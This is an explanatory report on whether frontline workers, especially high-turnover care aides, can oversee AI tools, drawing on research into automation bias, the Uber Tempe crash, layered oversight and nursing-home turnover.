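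According to Green, most of the evidence points the other way, and people err both when they follow algorithms and when they override them. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges regularly depart from defendants' risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. Green treats the Allegheny hotline, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors, as an exception.

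Green also sees a mismatch in the job, because an agency usually buys an algorithm that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. This is a serious problem for an aide who receives a message about a ten-day trend in a resident's heart rate. It matters less for a fall sensor, which a home buys for constant monitoring rather than better judgement.

Green also argues that if people can't provide the protection that oversight promises, requiring it lets an agency adopt a system it would otherwise have had to fix or reject. The requirement also shifts blame onto the people using the system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective and the commanding officer were at fault,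 but the chief and the vendors had chosen the system.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for effective oversight, but warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

### What Green would require first

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify the system in writing before using it, and then get approval from the public or an elected body. Green does not want to remove the human and let the algorithm run.

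One question the justification has to answer is whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little judgement, the algorithm can largely make it, and too much human involvement could make decisions worse. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of judgement, people should decide alone. If only one of those conditions holds, people should still decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

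Green also proposes testing whether the intended overseers can oversee the AI. Developers would run laboratory tests, first with ordinary people and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring after launch. If the tests didn't show that people could do the job, the agency would not be allowed to rely on them.

In a care home, this would mean giving aides a mix of correct and incorrect alerts before anyone signs a contract. A single home could hardly run such a test, though a vendor or a large chain could. Turnover adds a problem that Green does not discuss. In a home with 100 percent turnover, most of the aides who took the test could be gone within a year, so the result would be a poor guide to how the current staff perform unless the test had included people in their first weeks.

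Green concedes that better training and design may improve oversight, and says that how much they can improve it is an open empirical question. One promising method is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the algorithm's.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a worker who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it, to a car's crumple zone. A crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but here the person nearest the system protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

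One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room gave them no direct reading of the cooling water level, and managers had put up with clogged filters for weeks. Newspapers still reported the accident mainly as human error. Elish finds a more formal version of the problem in aviation, where an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the failure can only be attributed to the pilot.

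Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known, the facts came out slowly, and by the time the press covered the accidents, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects crumple zones mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator seems to have had a chance to act. The article is more about public perceptions of blame than legal liability.

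### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, employed to watch the system and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

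The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It switched between classing her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases to avoid braking hard for false alarms. After that second it would not brake hard if the crash had become unavoidable. The design relied on Vasquez to step in.

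Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it, including about five of the last six seconds before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit, while an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

The board named her distraction as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's failings as contributing causes: poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators, and no adequate measures against the complacency that comes with watching automation. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed any of Vasquez's. Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while it was driving. In Volvo's simulations,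 that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. (Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing were further contributing factors.)

The criminal case went differently. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so Yavapai County took over the charging decision. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The letter also recommended that police investigate Vasquez further, according to *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash* (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019). The safety board did not adopt its findings on Uber until that November. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. She pleaded guilty to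 endangerment in July 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

Elish also discusses the crash, but wrote before the final report, when it was still unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at her phone or the company's tablet. It was her phone, which makes this a weaker example of misplaced blame, since she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. Still, several parties contributed, and the person in the driver's seat was the one convicted of a crime. Something similar could happen on a smaller scale in a care home. An aide who taps "false alarm" leaves a timestamped record, but it will not show who decided to put one aide on the night shift or who set the sensor's threshold.

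Vasquez had done three weeks of training before the Tempe crash, had completed the route 73 times and had won a performance award, so the case should not be cited as one about untrained workers. The NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor and pointed instead to research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail, a problem that keeping staff longer would not by itself solve.

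### When a check makes results worse

A worker who is unfairly blamed might still do some good. The stronger objection to frontline oversight is that an inexpert check can make results worse than no check, and simple arithmetic shows when this happens.

Suppose an AI system gives yes-or-no outputs, and let a be the share that are correct. The overseer corrects a share h of the system's errors, and wrongly overrides a share f of its correct outputs. Accuracy after the check is then a + (1 − a)h − af. The middle term is the errors that the overseer removes, and the last is the errors that the overseer adds. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the check helps only when

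(1 − a)h > af.

The more accurate an AI system is, the fewer correct outputs an overseer can wrongly override before oversight does net harm. If a system is 95 percent accurate, 1,000 outputs contain 50 errors, and an overseer who corrects 40 percent of errors fixes 20. If the overseer also wrongly overrides more than 20 of the 950 correct outputs, about 2.1 percent, oversight adds more errors than it removes. At 99 percent accuracy, there are only ten errors and the same overseer fixes four, so the limit falls to four of the 990 correct outputs, or 0.4 percent.

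Missed errors and false overrides are often not equally harmful. If a missed error is k times as harmful as a false override, the condition becomes k(1 − a)h > af, and the limit on f rises in proportion to k. The table shows that limit for an overseer who corrects 40 percent of errors.

| AI accuracy | Equal costs | Missed error costs 5 times as much | Missed error costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
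| 90% | 4.4% | 22% | 89% |
| 95% | 2.1% | 11% | 42% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 8.1% |

So a fairly poor overseer may be worth having where the system's errors are dangerous and a needless override does little harm. For example, if software reports a resident's vital signs as normal and the aide wrongly doubts it, the nurse makes an unnecessary visit, whereas a missed error could leave an infection untreated.

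Fall alerts are the opposite case, because a false override leaves someone on the floor and a correct one only saves a walk. In the home with 72 fall alerts a week, two of them real, an aide who dismisses 40 percent of the false ones without looking saves 28 walks. If leaving one resident on the floor is as bad as 200 wasted walks, dismissing alerts this way is worthwhile only if the aide dismisses fewer than 7 percent of the real falls. An aide who goes to the room each time saves no walks but makes very few false overrides.

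No study appears to have measured how often care aides, new or experienced, correct an AI system's errors or wrongly override its correct outputs, so this example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of turnover. In the example, an experienced aide corrects 60 percent of errors and wrongly overrides 1 percent of correct outputs, while a newcomer corrects 20 percent and wrongly overrides 4 percent. If the system is 95 percent accurate, the experienced aide's checks raise accuracy by about two percentage points and the newcomer's lower it by nearly three. If all the aides do an equal share of the checking, their checks lower accuracy overall once newcomers make up more than about 42 percent of them.

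If everyone is equally likely to leave, checking in a home with 100 percent turnover does net harm when newcomers take more than about six and a half months to become as good as the experienced aides. At England's turnover of 23.6 percent, that threshold rises to more than two years.

### Experiments on people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

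The average includes both gains and losses. Combining people with the AI improved performance by 0.46 over people alone when they were the better of the two, but lowered it by 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the human made the final decision, as an overseer with the power to override would.

Two tasks from a single study show the difference. Both used an AI system that was 73 percent accurate, with the same interface and the same pool of participants. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent and people with the AI scored 69 percent, four points below the AI alone. By the formula above, they must have wrongly overridden at least 5 percent of the AI's correct answers. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 percent and people with the AI scored 90 percent, so they corrected at least 63 percent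 of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

If that holds in care work, it is a problem for new workers. Those who are weak at a task would also tend to be weak at judging when to override the AI, so their oversight would be least effective on the outputs where they most need help.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text and images. It used AI agents to find, screen and analyse the studies, and by late October 2026 had 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was much the same, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of people alone or AI alone. The loss rests on only 171 results, since few experiments tested the AI by itself. The paper's own checks of the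 automated process were small, and results varied widely between experiments. People and AI did better when they divided the work between them, though the analysis cannot show that the division caused the improvement.

In care work, the newer analysis applies mostly to tools such as software that writes up visits, because it excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids. The earlier one is closer to sensors and risk scores. Neither matches a night shift very closely. In the hotel and bird tasks, participants saw the item, the AI's prediction and sometimes a description of its accuracy, whereas an aide can also go and look. "AI alone" is also not an option for a fall alert, because a person has to help anyone who has fallen.

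### What average accuracy leaves out

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that where rare errors are extremely harmful, it may be worth keeping a person who reduces them, even if the AI is more accurate on average. This is the high-k case in the table. But the person helps only if they catch the rare, severe errors, and their overall h does not measure that. Someone who corrects 40 percent of errors might be fixing misspelled names in visit notes and missing a wrong dose. A worker who stays four months may also never have seen one of these rare errors before.

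Another reply is that nobody knows a, the system's true accuracy. The break-even condition makes human oversight look harmful at 99 percent accuracy, but for care tools such figures often come from the vendor. Gaube and colleagues add that a system's performance can degrade over time. If a monitor sold as 99 percent accurate is really 80 percent accurate in a particular building, the limit on false overrides rises from 0.4 percent to 10 percent, and a mediocre overseer becomes useful. This is a good argument against removing people because of a vendor's accuracy claim, but it does not show that the people are good enough, because their rates of catching errors (h) and of false overrides (f) are just as unknown. Green would answer that the organisation should have measured all three before it started.

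An overseer can also notice harm that accuracy figures don't measure. Gaube and colleagues count judgements about justice and fairness as part of oversight, along with spotting wrong outputs. For example, a bed alarm might sound whenever a resident with dementia gets up at night. It might be right every time, yet frighten him so much that he no longer goes to the toilet. An aide could notice this within a week, perhaps on the first night, but an accuracy test would not reveal it. Green's objection still applies, because even a perfect overseer of individual outputs cannot repair a system that should not be there. The aide can comfort the resident and silence the alarm each time it sounds, but only someone with authority over the home's equipment can have it removed.

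## The case for making oversight the organisation's job

To deal with unreliable overseers, Green would require an agency to show that its staff can oversee a system before adopting it. Other writers would rather not depend on any single overseer. They want to share the work among procedures, records and several layers of people, so that other checks may catch what a newcomer misses. This approach is attractive for an employer whose staff keep changing, but it assumes that an organisation can stay reliable despite that turnover. Evidence from warships, shops, factories and nursing homes is mixed on whether it can.

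### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues say an organisation has to set up oversight deliberately, by naming the people responsible, training them and fitting them into its structure. They argue for at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs as they appear, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight reviews many outputs, often over days or weeks, and changes the system or how people work with it so that an error does not recur. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to insist on retraining the model.

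People in every layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Anyone who finds a problem they cannot fix passes it to another layer. In the radiology case, the radiologist overrides one wrong finding and a clinical safety officer reviews the pattern across patients. A governance committee may then limit the tool to certain groups, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor. One person can hold several roles, as the radiologist does by both using the tool and overseeing it.

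Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. This was a good way to find confusion in the design of oversight. In the hiring case, for example, it showed that two official overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. But they did not measure whether layered oversight catches more errors than a single overseer does.

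### Layers in the 50-aide home

A nursing home with 50 aides and 50 departures a year might divide the work like this.

| Layer | Who could hold it | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The aide on shift, with the shift nurse for doubtful cases | One alert and one resident | Go to the room, override the alert, escalate |
| Systemic | A senior nurse with a few hours a week set aside, plus the vendor's engineers | Logs of alerts, overrides and falls across the home | Change a threshold, move a sensor, demand a repair |
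| Compliance | The administrator, or a compliance officer if the home belongs to a chain | Training records, incident reports, the contract | Keep untrained staff off the task, report incidents, suspend the system |

The gain is clearest for faults that only show over time. Suppose the sensors normally catch two real falls a week and a software update halves that. A new aide would not have been there long enough to notice, but the senior nurse can check the log. After four weeks it shows about four falls instead of the usual eight. If falls happen independently of one another, a count that low would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the nurse might dismiss it. After eight weeks it shows about eight instead of sixteen, which would occur by chance only about one time in 45, so the nurse has good reason to suspect a fault, but only after two months.

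It also depended on what the aides recorded. If they tap "false alarm" when a resident has fallen and climbed back into bed, the log undercounts falls. A drop in recorded falls could mean that residents are falling less or that the system is missing falls, and the organisation can't tell which unless aides also record the people they find on the floor with no alert. The systemic layer can make up for a newcomer's limited knowledge of past events, but it still relies on aides to report what happens in residents' rooms.

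The upper layers lose people too. Abt Global's *Association Between Staff Turnover and Nursing Home Quality*, which covers 13,631 US homes, puts average annual turnover at about 44 percent for registered nurses and 46 percent for all nursing staff. On average, each home also lost one administrator. The 46 percent figure is less than half the near-100 percent usually quoted for nursing assistants, who are most of the nursing staff, so the sources must count departures differently, perhaps in how they treat people who leave within weeks. If aides turn over at 100 percent a year and nurses at 44, and the risk of leaving stays constant through the year, the chance that a particular aide and nurse are both still there at the end of it is about 24 percent. A home whose systemic layer depends on what one nurse knows is therefore still exposed to turnover.

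### Planning for overseers who fail

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at the Oxford Internet Institute who also worked on the Gaube framework, expects overseers to sometimes be incompetent or badly motivated, and asks how institutions could be designed to account for that. His model is democracy, where fixed terms, courts and the separation of powers are all based on distrust of people in office, and citizens can trust the system more because of them. Laux calls the equivalent for AI "institutionalised distrust".

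Laux separates people who can influence a decision while it is being made, such as the aide answering an alert, from people who can only correct it afterwards, such as an auditor reading the logs. Either may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. The aide may want to finish the round, and the auditor may want the vendor to hire them again next year.

There are six remedies: public justification of the system and its oversight, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability through complaints and courts, and transparency. Some fit care work awkwardly. Periodic mandates mean rotating auditors so that nobody grows too close to the company under review, and Laux admits that rotation loses experience. Among aides, turnover already causes that loss and brings little of the benefit, because a night aide was never likely to grow too close to a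 sensor company. Rotation makes more sense for an outside auditor.

Collective decisions are also difficult, because they can require more staff than a workplace has. Laux suggests that the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match can be read as a guard against bad incentives. It is a weak way to pool judgement, since two people are almost always too few for their errors to cancel out. A third would help, but a care home may have only one worker on duty at night.

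Laux developed these ideas from political theory, using the draft AI Act and thinking mainly of public bodies, so they are design principles rather than tested results. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a later paper by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for countering automation bias between providers and deployers. A home that assumes the vendor is watching for drift should probably check that the contract requires it.

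### How aircraft carriers stay reliable

The best-known evidence that an organisation can keep working well as its people leave comes from the US Navy. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) tried to explain how aircraft carriers launch and land jets safely with young, largely inexperienced crews. They followed two carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, under four captains. Almost the whole crew changed about every 40 months, and half the officers left each year.

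Rochlin and his colleagues found several things that kept knowledge on board the carrier. The most important was a pool of chief petty officers, senior enlisted specialists with long service who moved between similar ships. Many officers and some of the crew had also served on other carriers, and because people left at different times, the ship never lost everyone at once. Training was constant, so all but the most junior were teaching somebody while learning their own job, and the researchers describe the ship as "one gigantic school".

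The ship also checked critical decisions many times. Before each landing, crews set four arresting-gear engines, which control the cables that stop the aircraft, to match its weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship might listen as others read out the settings. If each listener independently caught half of all wrong settings, all twelve would miss the same one only about once in 4,000 times, while a lone aide with the same ability would miss half. Independence is hard to achieve, but the Navy got some of it by putting the engines in separate compartments with separate teams, so that a shared mistake could arise only in the control tower, where other checks applied.

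Finally, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to halt flight operations if they saw a danger. Nobody punished sailors who were wrong, and superiors often publicly congratulated those who were right. An aide who has learned that the nurse sighs at uncertain calls works under nearly the opposite rule.

Aircraft had made 250,000 landings on the *Enterprise*, involving roughly a million engine settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced crew estimated that the entire fleet had six or seven serious errors in twenty years. But the Navy did not record wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so the study cannot show how much of this record came from listeners catching mistakes and how much from crew making few of them.

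Rochlin and colleagues go further and credit the turnover itself with making the ships safer. Newcomers questioned old habits, procedures had to be robust enough for new people to follow, and nobody had time to grow complacent. This is plausible, and it would address the problem that made Vasquez's experience so little use in Tempe. But it is untested, because they had no otherwise similar carrier with a stable crew for comparison. They chose organisations that were already succeeding and call their conclusions preliminary. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that this line of research covered subunits, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole organisation.

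### Why a home care visit is a long way from a flight deck

The carrier's crew turnover was low by the standards of American care work. The ship replaced its whole crew in 40 months, a rate of about 30 percent a year, which is a little above that of England's care workforce and well under half that of US home care. The pattern of departures also differs. If sailors serve tours of about 40 months and arrive at a steady pace, about 7 or 8 percent of the crew have been aboard for under three months and 70 percent for over a year. In a nursing home with 100 percent turnover, where everyone is equally likely to leave, 22 percent of staff have been there for under three months and 37 percent for over a year.

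The Navy also knew roughly when each person would leave, and replacements arrived with basic training from schools on shore. Even so, when one carrier lost just two weeks of its preparation period to save money, the researchers saw noticeably higher risks to people and equipment, and the crew were unhappy with their own performance. The lost time was about as long as all the training federally required for a nursing assistant.

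Private homes are even less like the flight deck, because home care workers usually work alone, without a dozen colleagues listening. *The cooperative difference*, a study of worker-owned home care agencies, describes conditions in the wider industry that are nearly the opposite of the Navy's. Training is limited and its standards vary. Other members of the care team rarely ask for the workers' input or act on it, and some supervisors manage by punishment. A worker in those conditions who suspects that a medication dispenser is wrong has nobody nearby to ask and some reason to keep quiet.

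Some of the Navy's methods would still work in care settings. Letting any worker halt a device without fear of blame takes very few resources, and an agency could pay for someone experienced to answer the phone. But constant training and overlapping roles take spare staff time, which is scarce both in a nursing home on a short-staffed night shift and at an agency paid by the visit.

### Shops, procedures and turnover

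*Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) is a closer match for lightly trained frontline staff. It uses 48 months of turnover data from a large retail chain's US stores and measures performance by profit margin and customer service. On average, higher turnover was associated with worse performance, but the effect depended on process conformity, meaning how closely a workplace follows its set procedures. Rising turnover did pronounced harm in stores whose managers tolerated departures from the chain's standard procedures, but no measurable harm where managers enforced them.

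All the stores belonged to one chain and presumably had much the same rulebook, but managers differed in whether they made people use it. That is encouraging for a care company, which can write one procedure for alerts and enforce it everywhere. The study's main weakness as evidence of cause is that managers who enforce procedures may also be better in other ways, such as training people properly and drawing up sensible rotas.

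Ton and Huckman limit their advice to work that depends on repeating known tasks. Some of an aide's oversight is like that, such as going to the room, checking for injury and recording what was there. But an aide also has to realise when a correct alarm is terrifying a resident, which is not a known, repeated task and would be hard to cover in a manual. Sales figures are also a poor guide to rare errors, because a shop could miss every one of them for a year without its profit margin changing.

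Later findings suggest that procedures protect performance from turnover only up to a point. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) followed 30 divisions of one agency. For tasks with high process conformity, performance improved with some turnover, then declined as turnover rose further. An American nursing home could easily have enough turnover to be on the declining side, but a study of another kind of organisation can't establish that.

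Few jobs are more standardised than factory assembly, yet *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* (2020) links departures from assembly lines to more products failing in customers' hands. Many workers quit just after payday. That timing has little to do with how well a line is running, so the researchers could use it to isolate the effect of the departures. Each extra percentage point of weekly turnover raised failures by 0.74 to 0.79 percent. In weeks away from payday, lines with higher turnover produced an estimated 2 to 3 percent more failures. These effects are modest, but they suggest that procedure cannot fully stand in for people even in work this standardised.

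Procedures also need enough people to carry them out. According to strategy+business, a separate paper by Ton on a retailer with more than 260 stores linked understaffing to lower profits, partly because overworked employees followed set processes less well. Turnover causes understaffing whenever a post stays empty.

### What turnover does in nursing homes

Nursing homes already have some of the safeguards that the organisational view recommends, including care plans, written records, nurses who supervise the aides and government inspections. The evidence suggests that these are not enough to keep the harm from turnover small, although estimates of its size depend heavily on the method used.

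The simplest method, comparing homes with high and low turnover, can mislead because a badly run home may both drive staff away and give poor care, without the departures causing the poor care. *Health Care Staff Turnover and Quality of Care at Nursing Homes* (Shen and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by comparing each home with itself in periods of higher and lower turnover. It used payroll records of 1.06 billion shifts at 15,869 US homes, nearly all of them, between 2017 and 2019. Higher turnover was associated with lower quality, as HCPLive's *Staff Turnover Rates in Nursing Homes Linked to Lower Quality of Care* reports. This method accounts for anything about a home that stays the same, such as its building or town, but not for changes that coincide with turnover, such as a new owner who cuts budgets and drives people out.

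Antwi and Bowblis tested causation more directly in *The impact of nurse turnover on quality of care and mortality*, using data on California nursing homes from 2005 to 2011, a period that includes the Great Recession. When unemployment rises, more nurses stay because they have fewer other jobs to go to, for reasons unrelated to how well their own home is run. Using only the changes in turnover that tracked unemployment, they estimated that a 10 percentage point rise in turnover causes 2.2 extra deficiencies at a home's yearly inspection, an increase of 19.3 percent. A simple correlation in the same data suggested an increase of 1 percent.

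That gap is startling, and its direction is odd. Upjohn Institute's *When nurses leave nursing homes, patient care suffers even more than suspected* gives poor management as an example of what simple comparisons overlook. But if poor management both drove nurses away and damaged care, a simple comparison would overstate the harm from turnover, and here it showed almost none. Perhaps good managers also create turnover by dismissing weak staff, or errors in the turnover data weakened the measured link. The larger estimate assumes that unemployment affects inspection results only through turnover, but a recession could also bring homes better applicants. The true effect may well lie between the two figures.

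None of this measures whether staff catch AI errors, and the deficiencies inspectors cite cover everything from kitchens to paperwork. Still, it is the closest available evidence for the 50-aide home, and it suggests that the usual records and supervisors do not fully make up for the loss of staff.

The effect of turnover also depends on who is left. *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?* notes that research has found no consistent link between overall turnover and performance, and argues for looking at how skilled the leavers, stayers and newcomers are. *Unit-Level Voluntary Turnover Rates and Customer Service Quality* found that turnover harmed service more in larger units and in those with a greater concentration of newcomers. A home with 30 long-serving aides should therefore cope better than one where everybody is fairly new, even if both lose 50 people a year.

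### Keeping people instead

The rival remedy is to reduce turnover. PHI's *The Path Forward* (2025) attributes decades of high turnover to poor pay, limited training and a lack of advancement. It calls for better wages and a national set of skills at entry, specialty and advanced levels, with credentials that workers can take between employers. PHI campaigns for these workers, but independent research supports its case on aides' pay. *Heterogeneous effects of nursing staff wages on turnover* isolated wage differences that individual homes had not chosen in response to their own staffing problems, and found that higher wages went with lower turnover among nursing assistants. The results for registered and licensed practical nurses were not statistically significant. A pay rise might therefore reduce turnover in the real-time layer without making the nurses responsible for the systemic layer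 any less likely to leave.

Unions are another route. UCLA Health's *Unions play key role in keeping direct care workers in the workforce* reports a study by Gusoff and colleagues, published in JAMA Network Open in April 2026. They used a US government household survey covering 18,200 direct care workers from 2009 to 2024 to compare how many had left direct care.

| Employer | Unionised workers who left | Non-unionised workers who left |
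|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 45% |
| Non-profit | 34% | 47% |
| For-profit | 35% | 46% |
| Public | 40% | 41% |

Across all public employers, 39 percent of workers left, compared with 42 percent at for-profit ones. The gap in turnover between unionised and other workers was large in private organisations and almost absent in public ones.

The data are cross-sectional and self-reported, so the study cannot show that unions caused the difference. Workers who already plan to stay have more reason to organise, and unionised jobs may have been better to begin with. PHI's *The Union Effect for Direct Care Workers* (2025) found that unionised workers earn $1.39 an hour more. Higher pay could be part of how unions keep people, or it could simply reflect better employers.

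The exit rates are also roughly double those that Kim and Stepick found, with 19 percent of workers leaving direct care within a year. The two teams tracked occupations differently, and small differences in how a survey classifies someone's job can look like a career change. These differences should distort the comparison between unionised and other workers less than they distort the totals.

A more basic limitation for oversight is that the study counts only departures from care work, so an aide who moves from one home to another counts as retained, although the first home now has a newcomer in that post. Dean, McCallum and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Unions and Staff Turnover in US Nursing Homes*, looked at departures from the home itself, using 2021 figures. Turnover was 1.7 percentage points lower in unionised homes, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Union Presence* (2023). The difference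 was 9 points in counties where more than three quarters of homes were unionised and 1.2 points elsewhere, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Unions may reduce nursing home staff turnover*. Their study was also cross-sectional.

Even if unions cause all of that 9-point difference, the staff on a night shift would be only slightly more experienced. If every aide is equally likely to leave, cutting turnover at the 50-aide home from 100 to 91 percent would raise the share of aides with over a year's tenure from 37 to 40 percent. Cutting turnover by a quarter would raise it to 47 percent. Reaching England's rate would raise it to 79 percent, but nothing in these studies achieves close to that large a change.

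Managers can reduce turnover more quickly, though the effect tends to fade. In *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover, and Performance*, the head of a retail chain asked managers at randomly chosen stores to do what they could to reduce quitting. Quits fell by a fifth to a quarter for nine months, then gradually rose until a reminder restored the effect. The managers took the time for this from customer service, and sales did not change. A 2025 review of aged care, *A systematic, integrative review exploring supports that promote the retention of employees*, reports that retention improved significantly at first when nursing homes brought in a dedicated retention specialist, but the effect had declined by six and twelve months.

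A home with little money might do best to spend it on keeping a core of experienced aides, who could do for the home roughly what chief petty officers do for an aircraft carrier. That means paying more for experience, which now earns an extra 7p an hour in England, and putting one of those aides on nights.

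## Whether less experienced workers defer more to AI

Paying to keep experienced aides makes more sense if they are less likely than newcomers to be misled by a faulty AI system. Researchers have tested versions of this idea on radiologists, pathologists, army cadets and online volunteers, but apparently not on care aides. The results mostly suggest that inexperienced people defer more, though "inexperienced" means something different in almost every experiment.

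A worker can lack three kinds of experience. Task experience is time spent doing the job, such as reading scans or looking after frail people. AI experience is general familiarity with AI. System experience is time spent using a particular product in a particular workplace, including seeing it go wrong.

When an aide leaves, the home always loses that aide's experience with its system. It loses task experience only if the replacement is new to care. Turnover should make little difference to the staff's general experience with AI, because the new aide is about as likely as the old one to have used a chatbot.

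### Students with an unreliable aid

The best-known early experiment dates from 1999 and used simple automation, not modern AI. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes how 80 students used a basic flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in line, watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had an automated aid that announced these events. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

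Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew the gauges and map were always right. Overall, the aid still raised correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

These students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82 percent when the true figure was 94 percent, but they still made errors by following it. Because everyone in the experiment was a beginner, it can't show whether experts would have done better, though Aviation Today (2000) treated the results as a warning about cockpit design. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that adding a crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error, so putting two new aides on the same shift might not help much either.

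### Radiologists with months or years of practice

Two experiments on radiologists directly compare levels of task experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced group had 11 radiologists, who had interpreted mammograms for an average of five months.

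*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used a commercial AI product for detecting weak, bulging arteries in brain scans. Nine radiologists, three at each of three experience levels, read 20 scans with the AI and without it, at least four weeks apart. The AI gave a false alert on ten of the scans. The beginners were trainees with 6 to 12 months in brain imaging.

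| Readers | Dratsch and colleagues: rated correctly, right suggestion | Dratsch and colleagues: rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Kim and colleagues: falsely flagged artery rated certainly clear, without AI | Kim and colleagues: same artery, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

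In the mammogram experiment, all three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were right. The groups differed only when the suggestions were wrong, so an employer looking at ordinary results could not have told which readers could catch an error. Even the very experienced group misread more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. Scores on these cases also varied a good deal within each group, with standard deviations of 9 to 14 points.

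Every reading in that experiment came with a suggestion, so some inexperienced readers might have got the same cases wrong without one. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The brain-scan experiment used a real AI and included readings without it. In those readings, trainees and specialists judged the falsely flagged arteries about equally well, which suggests that the alert swayed the trainees. The change with AI was statistically significant for trainees (p = 0.002) but not for the other two groups, though three readers per group is very few.

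The trainees also gained the most from the AI. They found 69 percent of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. So they more readily believed the AI whether it was right or wrong, and whether that helps overall depends on how often it is wrong.

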